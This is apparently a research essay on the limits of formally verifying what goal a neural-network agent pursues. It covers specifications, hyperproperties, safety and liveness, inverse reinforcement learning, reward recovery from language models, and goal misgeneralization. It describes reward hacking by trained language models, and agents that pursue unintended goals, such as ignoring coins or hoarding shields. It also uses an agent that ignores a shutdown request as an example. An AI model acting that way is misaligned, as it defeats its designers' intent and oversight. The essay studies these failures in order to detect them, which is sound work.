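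When there are finitely many inputs, an input-output specification can capture a set of policies exactly when every mixture of two members is also a member. For such a set, we can use the specification that allows, at each input, whatever some member does there. Any policy $h$ that satisfies this specification belongs to the set. To see this, start with any member and go through the inputs one at a time, replacing its output with $h$'s. Some member gives the same output as $h$ at that input, so each step mixes two members and the result stays in the set. After the last input, the result equals $h$.

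Adding more input-output specifications doesn't help express how a system acts over time. If a network must satisfy several at once, like the ten for ACAS Xu, they are equivalent to a single specification that allows, at each input, only the outputs they all allow.

### One and the same goal

Suppose the agent can also see whether it is morning or evening, but the time of day doesn't affect where its moves lead. Suppose also that only the four end places count as possible goals. One policy always goes to Server 1 and another always goes to Server 2, so each pursues a single goal. A mixture of the two goes to Server 1 in the morning and Server 2 in the evening. The mixture satisfies every input-output specification that both original policies satisfy, so no such specification is satisfied by exactly the policies that pursue a single goal.

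There are now 36 policies, and ten of them end in the same place at both times. Again, a specification that accepts all ten must accept all 36.

The mixture isn't an exotic object that no network could compute. Let $t$ be 0 in the morning and 1 in the evening, and suppose that two ReLU networks $f$ and $g$ score each move with a number between 0 and $M$. Then

$$h = \max(f - Mt,\ 0) + \max(g - M(1-t),\ 0)$$

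equals $f$ in the morning and $g$ in the evening. It is an ordinary ReLU network, made by running $f$ and $g$ side by side and adding a few neurons.

The argument that the mixture has no single goal depends on first deciding which inputs are irrelevant to goals. If goals can refer to the time or the door, every policy fits some goal. The mixture's goal, for example, could be "Server 1 in the morning and Server 2 in the evening".

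A goal that has already been named is easier to specify. "Always goes to Server 1" just means choosing Corridor at the Hub and Server 1 in the Corridor. More generally, in a known Markov decision process, a deterministic policy is optimal from every state exactly when it takes an optimal action in every state, so one can calculate the optimal actions in advance and use them as the allowed outputs. Leaving the goal open is harder because the requirement becomes "there is some goal such that, for every input, the action serves it", and an input-output specification contains only the "for every input" part.

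### Listing the permitted policies

If there are finitely many inputs, we can list every permitted policy and check whether the network matches one of them. Such a list can express any requirement on the policy, because it can include two policies without including mixtures of them. But the list can be very long, since there are $k^n$ policies when the agent has $k$ actions at each of $n$ inputs. If the agent sees the hour instead of just morning or evening, there are $6^{24}$ policies with the door open, or about $4.7 \times 10^{18}$. A list of only those that end in the same place at every hour would have 33,554,434 entries.

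Nearly all of the permitted policies differ only in what they would do in a Corridor they never enter, so there is a shorter way to check them. "Ends in Off at every hour" is an input-output specification, as are the corresponding statements for the other three places. A policy pursues a single goal if it satisfies at least one of the four, so four runs of a verifier are enough to check it. The mixing argument doesn't apply to specifications joined by "or", because $f$ may satisfy one and $g$ another, while the mixture satisfies neither.

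This works when there are few candidate goals and someone can state them all. It doesn't help with goals that nobody thought to include. When inputs are continuous, as they are for ACAS Xu, there is no finite list of whole policies.

### Comparing several inputs

A specification can also refer to several inputs at once. Computer security needed such specifications long before neural network verification did. Clarkson and Schneider represent a system by the set of its traces, where a trace is the sequence of states in one run. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has it if each of its traces is in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, so it can depend on how a system's traces relate to each other.

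Noninterference is an example of a hyperproperty, which is a requirement on the set of all a system's runs. It requires that the commands of users with high clearance make no difference to what users with low clearance observe. One run is not enough to show a violation, because one also has to know what the low-clearance users would have observed without those commands. The requirement that the mean response time over all runs be under one second is also a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

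Seshia and colleagues apply this distinction to neural networks. Local robustness around a given photograph is a trace property, because a single altered picture can refute it. Robustness around every input is a hyperproperty, and so is monotonicity, which requires, for example, that a loan applicant with a higher income does no worse, all else being equal.

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, write the general form, for a network $N$ and $v$ inputs, as

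$$\forall (x_1, \dots, x_v) \in \mathcal{X}:\ \big(x_1, \dots, x_v, N(x_1), \dots, N(x_v)\big) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

For the time of day, $v$ is 2, $\mathcal{X}$ contains the pairs of inputs that differ only in the time, and $\mathcal{Y}$ requires the same move for both. Six of the 36 policies satisfy this constraint, and all six end in the same place morning and evening. The constraint is slightly too strong because it excludes the four policies that always go to Off or always go to Store but would make different moves in the Corridor at different times. A constraint must compare all four inputs to accept exactly the right ten policies.

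Boetius and Leue give a fairness example of the same form, in which people who differ only in a sensitive attribute must get the same classification. They consider this criterion too simple, because a network automatically meets it if it isn't given the attribute, and withholding the attribute doesn't ensure fairness in practice. The time of day raises the same problem, since an agent with no clock might still infer the time from how busy the building is.

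Such a comparison can be checked by copying the network, a technique known as self-composition. A small hand-built network generates the inputs to compare, each copy of the main network processes one of them, and another small network turns the results into a number that is at least 0 exactly when the comparison holds. Together these form a single larger network with an ordinary input-output specification, so existing verifiers can handle it. The mixing argument also applies to this larger network, but it causes no problem because a mixture of two doubled networks is generally not a doubled version of any one network.

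Clarkson and Schneider prove a general version of this result. A hyperproperty is $k$-safety if any violation shows up in at most $k$ finite runs, and checking it amounts to checking an ordinary property of $k$ copies of the system running side by side. Checking that preferences are consistent may take more than two copies. If an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no ranking fits all three choices, but any two of them are compatible, so detecting the conflict takes three copies. Longer cycles can take more. Some hyperproperties are not $k$-safety for any $k$. For example, suppose a system splits secrets into shares, and an attacker needs every share of a secret to reconstruct it. If a secret may have any number of shares, no fixed number of copies is enough to check that the system never reveals a whole secret.

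In theory, comparisons are no harder to verify than ordinary constraints. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that verifying three of them is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, the same as proving that a network's outputs stay within given limits. (A problem is co-NP-complete if finding a counterexample is NP-complete.) The three are noninterference, monotonicity, and a condition that the classification stays the same when a protected attribute changes. The last is the form needed to require that a classification not depend on the time of day.

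Wurm also warns that exact noninterference is the wrong requirement for a trained network. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network's output will depend on it at least a little. It is more useful to require that the output not depend appreciably on the secret, but checking this is in a harder complexity class. Comparing the chosen moves instead of the raw scores avoids part of this problem, because a small change in the scores usually doesn't change the choice.

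Comparisons are also easy to specify badly. If any two nearby inputs must get the same label, the network has to give every image the same label, because a chain of small steps connects any two images. As alternatives, Boetius and Leue discuss limiting how much the scores may change and adding an extra class for inputs near a boundary. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) requires matching labels only where the network is highly confident about one of the two inputs.

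In practice, properties that compare inputs are much harder to verify than properties of single inputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, tried to show that similar inputs produce similar outputs in 817 problems, on networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. An earlier tool, RaVeN, settled 115 of them, and their own method, SABRE, settled another 204. The remaining 61% were still open after time limits of seven minutes to two hours. On the ACAS Xu networks, the two tools together settled 109 of 230 problems, whereas the best tools now settle all of the standard single-input checks on those networks. This comparison is rough because the problems are different.

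SABRE tracks the difference between corresponding neurons in the two copies and splits a problem by whether that difference is positive or negative. Of the ACAS Xu problems that RaVeN could not settle, SABRE settled 67, while two methods that split on individual neurons settled 9 and 12. On one set of image networks, those two methods did better, settling 31 and 28 problems to SABRE's 23. SABRE is also incomplete, so more time would not necessarily settle the remaining problems.

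### Unrolling a fixed number of steps

"Never ends in Server 1" also concerns two inputs, the Hub and the Corridor. But whether the agent ever receives the Corridor as an input depends on its move at the Hub and on the layout of the building. Unrolling takes account of this by chaining copies of the policy together through an environment model. If $T$ gives the next state for each state and action, the door example needs two copies:

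$$s_1 = T(s_0, \pi(s_0)), \qquad s_2 = T(s_1, \pi(s_1))$$

The requirement is that $s_2$ is not Server 1, whether the door is locked or open. The chain is a single function from the starting state to the final state, so "never ends in Server 1" is an input-output specification for the chain. With the door open, $f$ and $g$ pass and the mixture fails, and of the six policies, only the five that should pass do.

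A verifier can handle the chain only if $T$ is written in a form it accepts, such as another small network. Wurm's proof relies on each neuron adding only a fixed amount to the logical formula that describes the network. The same reasoning covers a chain of $k$ steps if $T$ consists of similar arithmetic, so the problem stays in co-NP. But 100 steps of a 300-neuron network contain 30,000 neurons, and any looseness in the bounds for one step enlarges the range of inputs the verifier must consider at the next. If the environment is random, the chain must also cover every outcome that $T$ allows.

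### Safety and liveness

Unrolling covers a fixed number of steps, but requirements that something must never happen, or must eventually happen, have no time limit. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, divide such requirements according to whether a finite part of a run can violate them. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run stops, and a property as a set of such sequences.

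A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, any run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation could satisfy it. "Never enters Server 1" is a safety property, because once the agent is in Server 1, nothing can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it, so no finite run is enough to show a violation. "The agent eventually obeys a request to shut down" is a liveness property, because however long the agent has ignored the request, it might still obey.

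Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose an agent must not act before its operator approves a plan, and that approval must eventually come. The first requirement is a safety property. The second is a liveness property, and whether it is met depends on the operator.

Unrolling a policy for $k$ steps gives different results for different kinds of requirement:

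| Requirement | Can $k$ steps prove it? | Can $k$ steps refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never enters Server 1 | Only for the first $k$ steps | Yes, if a violation occurs within $k$ steps |
| Eventually obeys a shutdown request | Yes, if it always obeys within $k$ steps | No |
| Keeps reporting to its operator forever | No | No |

An exception is a system with finitely many states and no randomness in the policy or the environment. Once a run returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same loop forever, so unrolling for as many steps as there are states settles all three kinds of requirement. In the door example, two moves are enough. For larger systems, proving "never" normally requires an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains the start and that no permitted step leaves.

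One can also replace a liveness property with a stronger requirement that sets a deadline. "Obeys a shutdown request within five steps" is a safety property, and unrolling the system for enough steps can prove or refute it for a given request. Clarkson and Schneider similarly note that a limit on every response time in every run is a safety property, but a limit on the mean response time over all runs is not. A deadline excludes some acceptable systems, such as one that is occasionally slow but fast on average.

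No finite record of good behaviour can refute the claim that an agent will at some point enter a server room, because that claim is a liveness property.

### Region, form and environment

Input-output specifications can fall short for three separate reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

A specification may cover too small a region of inputs. Boetius and Leue criticise current practice because most specifications cover only small neighbourhoods of known inputs, and a network in use will very probably receive inputs outside all of them. Even the "global" image problems that Fukuda and colleagues study keep both inputs within 12/256 of one image at every pixel. A larger region solves this problem, and the specification can often keep the same form. The ACAS Xu specifications, for instance, restrict one input at a time but cover a wide range of encounters between aircraft. In the door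 example, adding the open door to the region is enough to separate Policy 1 from Policy 2.

This form of constraint may be too weak. With the door open and the time of day visible, there are only four inputs, and a specification can cover all of them and still fail to express "pursues the same goal". The region can't be enlarged to fix this because it already contains every input, so the specification has to compare inputs or name the goal.

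For robustness, covering a larger region of inputs does require a new form of specification. Around a known photograph, the correct label is fixed in advance, so a verifier can check each altered picture against it. An arbitrary input has no label fixed in advance, so the specification must compare the system's outputs on pairs of inputs. This may be why people often treat the region and the form of a specification as one problem.

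Finally, a constraint may leave out the environment. If someone swaps the two server rooms without changing what the agent sees, Policy 2 ends in a different room, although its output is the same at every input. No constraint on the policy alone can detect this difference, however many inputs it compares. To check whether a property has this problem, one can ask whether a complete table of the network's outputs would be enough to verify it. The table would be enough for "makes the same moves morning and evening", but "never ends in Server 1" also depends on the layout of the building.

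"Never ends in Server 1" therefore has two of these problems. An environment model shows which inputs matter, but a specification that restricts each input separately still can't express the requirement exactly. Seshia and colleagues encountered a version of this with an automatic braking system. They derived constraints on the inputs of the obstacle-recognition network from the requirement that the car keep a safe distance. They regard these constraints as a guide to where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification for the network.

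## Does complete knowledge of a policy reveal its goal?

Suppose we know a policy's output for every input the agent could receive and have an exact model of its environment. We could then predict every trajectory, so we would learn nothing more by watching the agent in that environment. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the agent's reward function from this information. The main obstacle is non-identifiability, which means that several different goals fit the same behaviour. This happens even with complete knowledge, and it gets worse if someone has seen the policy only on a limited region of inputs.

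### The rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Let $R$ list the reward of each state. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and let $P_a$ be the same table for an agent that always takes action $a$. The value $V$ of following the policy satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. That is, for every action $a$ and in every state,

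$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ \ge\ 0$$

Only $R$ is unknown, and each combination of a state and an action gives one linear inequality.

In the door example, let a run end as soon as the agent reaches Off, Store, Server 1 or Server 2, and let $r_X$ be the reward it collects on entering place $X$. With a discount factor of 0.9, Policy 2 is optimal exactly when these three inequalities hold, one each for the Corridor, the Hub with the door open and the Hub with the door locked:

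$$r_1 \ge r_2, \qquad r_C + 0.9\,r_1 \ge r_{\text{Store}}, \qquad r_{\text{Store}} \ge r_{\text{Off}}$$

To check a stated goal, we only need to put its numbers into these inequalities:

| Reward (0 for all other places) | Server 1 vs Server 2 | Corridor route vs Store | Store vs Off | Is Policy 2 optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for Server 1 | 1 ≥ 0 | 0.9 ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 0 | Yes |
| −1 for Off | 0 ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ −1 | Yes |
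| 1 for the Corridor | 0 ≥ 0 | 1 ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 0 | Yes |
| 1 for Store and for Server 1 | 1 ≥ 0 | 0.9 < 1 | 1 ≥ 0 | No |

The same check works in any finite environment that we know exactly. We solve one system of linear equations to find $V$, then make one comparison for each state and action.

A policy does not determine a single goal. Policy 2 could belong to an agent that wants to reach Server 1, one that only wants to avoid Off, or one that likes corridors. A reward of 0 everywhere also fits, because it turns every inequality into $0 \ge 0$ and so makes every policy optimal. Requiring the policy to be strictly better than all others rules out the zero reward but leaves many other rewards. For example, a reward of 1 for the Corridor, −1 for Off and −1 for Server 2 makes Policy 2 the unique optimum, although an agent with this reward likes Server 1 no better than Store.

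Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from other policies, which a linear program can find. In the door example, we can limit every reward to between −1 and 1 and add up how much better the chosen move is than the next best at each of the three decisions. The sum is $1.9\,r_1 + r_C - r_2 - r_{\text{Off}}$, which is largest when Server 1 and the Corridor get 1 and Server 2 and Off get −1. Policy 2 gives no evidence that the Corridor is as rewarding as Server 1, and the two get equal rewards only because of the criterion and the limits.

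The inequalities are more useful for ruling goals out. Policy 1 goes to Store even when the door is open, so if the agent plans optimally, its goal cannot be a reward for Server 1 alone. However, a reward of 0.95 for Store and 1 for Server 1 fits, since 0.95 is more than 0.9 × 1. An agent with these rewards would rather be in Server 1 and goes to Store only because the route through the Corridor takes an extra step.

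### Potential shaping

Potential shaping is one way to change a reward function without changing which policies are optimal, as a 1999 proof shows. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where the potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, with 0 for every state in which a run ends.

For example, start with a reward of 1 for entering Server 1, and let the potential be 5 at the Corridor and 0 elsewhere:

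| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hub → Corridor | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Corridor → Server 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Corridor → Server 2 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Hub → Off or Store | 0 | 0 |

The route to Server 1 has a discounted total of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 before shaping and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 after it. The route to Server 2 totals 0 in both cases. The Corridor's potential cancels because the agent gains it, discounted by one step, when it enters, and loses it when it leaves one step later, when the loss is discounted by the same factor.

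The shaped numbers seem to describe an agent that loves the Corridor and hates both servers, but the two reward functions imply the same preferences in every choice the agent can face from the Hub. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of what an optimal agent will do, but it matters if we want to read the reward function as a list of what the agent values.

### What optimal and noisy policies determine

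Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much various kinds of data determine about a reward function, assuming an unlimited amount of data. For optimal behaviour, they consider a policy that takes every optimal action with some probability, so that it reveals ties. A reward function $R$ fits this policy exactly when one can assign a value $\Psi(s)$ to each state such that

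$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$, with equality only for the actions the policy takes. Here $S'$ is the state that follows. The values $\Psi$ can be almost anything, and the other actions can fall short of them by any amount. So an optimal policy reveals which actions are best, but not by how much.

Policy 1 is optimal under a reward function where Store is worth 1 and Server 1 is worth 0.5, and also under one where Store is worth 0.95 and Server 1 is worth 1. If a builder adds a door straight from the Hub to Server 1, going to Store is still optimal under the first reward function, but going to Server 1 becomes optimal under the second.

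An agent that makes mistakes reveals more. A Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational policy chooses better actions more often, according to

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the best discounted total the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ is its rationality. With $\beta = 10$ and the door open, an agent that values Store at 1 and Server 1 at 0.5 goes to Store about 245 times as often as to the Corridor. If it values Store at 0.95 and Server 1 at 1, it goes to Store only 1.6 times as often. The frequency of each mistake shows how much the agent loses by making it.

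Skalse and colleagues prove that, if we know $\beta$, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping. In the door example, five moves are possible when the door is open, so there are five unknown rewards. The policy determines three differences, two at the Hub and one in the Corridor. That leaves two free numbers, the potentials of the Hub and the Corridor.

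The other kind of change moves reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, the mouse on ice in Kenton and colleagues' work on goal-directedness slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. A reward of 1 for choosing right and ending up on the right averages 0.75, as does a reward of 3 for choosing right and slipping left. No amount of behaviour on this ice can distinguish the two reward functions. But if sand on the ice stops the mouse slipping, choosing right is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second.

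Skalse and colleagues prove that if some actions have different effects in a new environment, then for any values one picks for those actions, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the actions exactly those values. The old behaviour therefore puts no limit on what those values could be. The result assumes that the reward for an action can depend on where it leads. Much of the problem disappears if only states can have rewards, because a move from one state to another then can't have a reward of its own.

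| Change to the reward function | Does an optimal policy reveal it? | Does a Boltzmann-rational policy reveal it? | Can it affect choices in a new environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | No | No | Not if the discount rate and the places where runs end stay the same |
| Moving reward between the results of one action | No | No | Yes |
| Changing how much worse the rejected actions are | No | Yes | Yes |

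The policy is enough to predict the agent's behaviour in the environment where we observed it, so we don't need a reward function there. A reward function would be most useful for predicting behaviour in new environments, where two of these three ambiguities do harm.

### Agents that may be irrational

These results assume that we know how the agent gets from its goal to its actions, including how often it makes mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who sees the policy $\pi$ knows only that $p(R) = \pi$.

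Any reward function can then explain any policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$. All of these pairs produce Policy 2:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for Server 1 | Finds the best plan |
| −1 for Server 1 | Finds the worst plan |
| 0 everywhere | Always makes Policy 2's moves |
| 1 for each move Policy 2 makes | Takes the highest immediate reward |
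| −1 for each move Policy 2 makes | Takes the lowest immediate reward |

Observing an agent in more environments doesn't always reveal its goal. An agent that wants Server 1 and plans perfectly makes the same moves in every environment as one that hates Server 1 and always chooses the worst plan for its goal. MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score can't distinguish these two agents either, as the example of the mouse that always runs away from the cheese showed.

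Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Applying a pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last three pairs in the table take only a few extra lines of code once we have the policy, so they are about as simple as any pair can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so the explanation in which the agent hates Server 1 is about as simple as the one in which it wants Server 1.

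This holds even for a Go program, which can be described compactly by a goal. The shortest program for its policy may well contain a search procedure and a rule for scoring the game, but one can label this whole program "planner" and set the reward to 0 without making it any longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible description of a human is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, and change their minds, about which choices are rational. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it may apply less to AI systems. A programmer who wrote a search procedure and a scoring rule separately knows which part is the goal, though the parts of a trained network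 aren't labelled in this way.

An assistant that knew nothing about how rational a person was, and acted on its best guess about that person's reward function, could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible mistake would cause. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People regularly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

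Any assumption about how an agent's goal produces its behaviour will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods for inferring rewards assume agents discount the future at a constant rate, while people seem to discount the near future more steeply. They cite an empirical study in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors. The model needs to be more accurate for learning an agent's intentions than for copying its behaviour, because copying doesn't require knowing its true goal.

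### Several environments and chosen experiments

If we assume that an agent is optimal or noisily rational, we can learn more about its goal by changing its environment. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first arises because adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the agent's preferences. No experiment could detect such a change, and we don't need to detect it. The second kind disappears if we observe optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics. That is impossible in practice, but observing a few well-chosen environments can already help.

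Changing the discount factor is one way to distinguish the original reward function in the shaping example from the shaped one. Suppose the agent is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$, so that the logarithm of the odds of choosing Corridor over Store equals the difference in their values. At a discount factor of 0.9, this difference is 0.9 for both reward functions. At 0.5, it is 0.5 for the original and 4.5 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 for the shaped one. The agent would therefore choose Corridor 1.6 times as often as Store under the original reward function and 12 times as often under the shaped one.

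An experimenter cannot adjust an agent's patience directly but can mimic a lower discount factor by ending its runs at random. If each run has a 4 in 9 chance of ending before every further step, a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as one of 0.5. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao et al., 2021) proves more generally that, for noisy agents whose rewards depend on the state and the action, the observed policies determine the reward function up to a constant if the environments or discount rates differ enough. For deterministic environments, *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives exact conditions under which a noisy agent's behaviour identifies its reward function, and efficient algorithms to test whether an environment meets them.

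An experimenter can also offer the agent gambles. Suppose Off is worth 0, and the Hub gets a lift that goes to Server 1 with probability $p$ and to Off otherwise. An optimal agent that values Store at 0.95 and Server 1 at 1 will take the lift once $p$ is more than 0.95. If it values Store at 1 and Server 1 at 0.5, it will never take the lift. Such gambles can distinguish two goals that both lead to Policy 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between gambles over whole runs determine the reward function up to its scale, its values on moves the agent can never make, and potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential. So these preferences don't reveal whether the agent values the Corridor for its own sake.

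These experiments assume that the agent keeps the same goal and knows what has changed. Policy 2 ignores a swap of the two server rooms, so an observer who assumed the agent knew about the swap would conclude that it had preferred Server 2 all along.

One way to deal with this problem is to find out what the agent believes. *General agents contain world models* proves that we can extract a model of the environment from any policy that can achieve many complex goals. Suppose the move from the Corridor to Server 1 sometimes fails. We let the agent choose between two goals for its next 100 attempts, failing at most $k$ times or failing more than $k$ times. Its first move shows which goal it chose. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome, so if it switches goals when $k$ is about 20, it is acting as if the move fails about 20% of the time.

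The estimate's error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps in the goals. The method gives no such guarantee for agents that are competent only at immediate goals. It recovers only what the agent expects to happen, not what it wants.

### Recovering the rewards of language models

Language models are a useful test case because researchers can train one on a known reward and check whether they can recover that reward from the model's behaviour. Training usually uses a reward model, a network that scores responses in place of a human judge. The language model may learn reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways that people didn't intend, such as by giving needlessly long answers.

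Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model before and after such training. They assume that training made each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ more or less likely according to its reward:

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The reward therefore equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed the response's probability, plus a constant for each prompt. The trained policy is Boltzmann-rational and makes a single choice, the whole response, so there are no intermediate steps for potential shaping to affect, and only the constant remains unknown. But the method assumes that training exactly reached the optimum of its objective.

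Beigi and colleagues recovered a reward by training a network to pick out the one response from the trained model among four from the original. They tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. When they trained the original model on the recovered reward, GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of the model they were imitating 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean that neither was better.

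This second result is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, different rewards can produce the same policy. DPO, a standard method that doesn't learn a separate reward function, reproduced the trained model's behaviour slightly better than their method did. They say they need only a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact one. They also broke the recovered reward down into features and used these to detect reward hacking, but this takes about 100 to 500 examples of the hacking, so it may miss kinds that nobody expected.

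Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and then inferred the reward from pairs of responses. They used the data in five rounds, and the distribution became narrower after each. The ambiguity in the early rounds mattered. The first-round reward fitted the data reasonably well, but a model trained on it learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive, off-topic and abruptly cut-off text. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true one.

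A narrow distribution doesn't mean the reward is correct. Bou and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features of the text. With more data, the distribution would usually narrow even if the true reward did not have this form. On a helpfulness task, the inferred reward picked the trained model's response about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also treat each response as a single action, as Beigi and colleagues do, so their results provide little evidence about goals that a model might pursue over many steps.

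Potential shaping becomes relevant again when researchers treat each word-piece as an action. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that fine-tuning a model on expert responses is equivalent, under standard assumptions, to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The paper recovers a reward for each word-piece and uses the theory of reward shaping to choose a version of that reward that is useful for further training. However, there is no reason to think that this version is the one the model "really" has.

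Another approach is to ask for a goal in words. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) has a language model read responses from successive stages of training and list the objectives the trained model appears to be optimising. The prompt requires objectives that an ordinary person can understand and that show a clear trend. These requirements are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They exclude the degenerate explanations, but they would also exclude a real objective that people found hard to describe.

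## Can two policies pass the same verification and pursue different goals?

In the door example, Policy 1 and Policy 2 both go to Store while the door is locked. Suppose the verified region contains only the Hub with a locked door. Whether an input-output specification holds over this region depends only on what a policy does there, so any specification that holds for one policy also holds for the other. This includes specifications that compare several inputs, as long as all of those inputs lie in the region.

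If two networks give the same output at every point in a region, even one with infinitely many inputs, any true statement about one network's outputs there is also true of the other's. An incomplete verifier may still return "unknown" for only one of them, but we can't infer from this what either network does outside the region.

### How many goals lead to the servers?

Choosing Store over Off fits many goals, and we can count how many of them would lead the agent to take the Corridor. Suppose the agent plans perfectly, and each of the four end places has its own per-step reward, drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent also discounts the future so little that one extra step on the way hardly matters.

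There are 24 equally likely rankings of the four places. The agent's choice of Store over Off rules out the 12 that put Off above Store. In 6 of the remaining 12, Store is the best place, so the agent also goes there when the door is open. In the other 6, one of the servers is best, so for half of the goals that fit the behaviour, the agent goes to a server once the door opens.

Discounting lowers this share a little, because the better server must now beat Store by enough to make up for the delay. Given that Store beats Off, Store's reward behaves like the higher of two random numbers, which is below $x$ with probability $x^2$. The better server's reward, $M$, has the same distribution, so the share is

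$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\gamma M)^2\right] = \frac{\gamma^2}{2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 40.5%. The share also depends on how many rooms are behind the door. With little discounting and $k$ rooms, it is $k/(k+2)$, so eight server rooms would raise it to 80%, although the agent would behave the same with the door locked.

This calculation treats goals as random draws. Training may favour some goals over others, so what trained agents actually do is a separate question.

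### Goal misgeneralization

Training cannot distinguish between two goals that call for the same behaviour in every training situation. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using small networks that played simple video games.

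One of the games was CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The agents trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin next to the wall at the right end. When the coin was in a random place instead, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

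When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin much less often, and more randomisation reduced the misses further.

"Run to the end" is only one description of what the agents learned. They might have been heading for the wall, or just moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent passed through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall. The agent's moves and its reward estimates therefore suggested different goals, neither of which was the coin.

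Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. In their definition, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally. In one example, they showed Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before working out a sum. When they asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model often asked "What's 6?" before answering. The ten dialogues were equally consistent with the goal of asking for missing values and the goal of always asking a question first.

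In another of their examples, the environment's rules stayed the same, but the agent spent longer in it after training. The agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. They trained it for 25 steps at a time, during which monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. Agents trained for 100 steps at a time did not do this. A proof that covered only the first 25 steps would have missed the problem.

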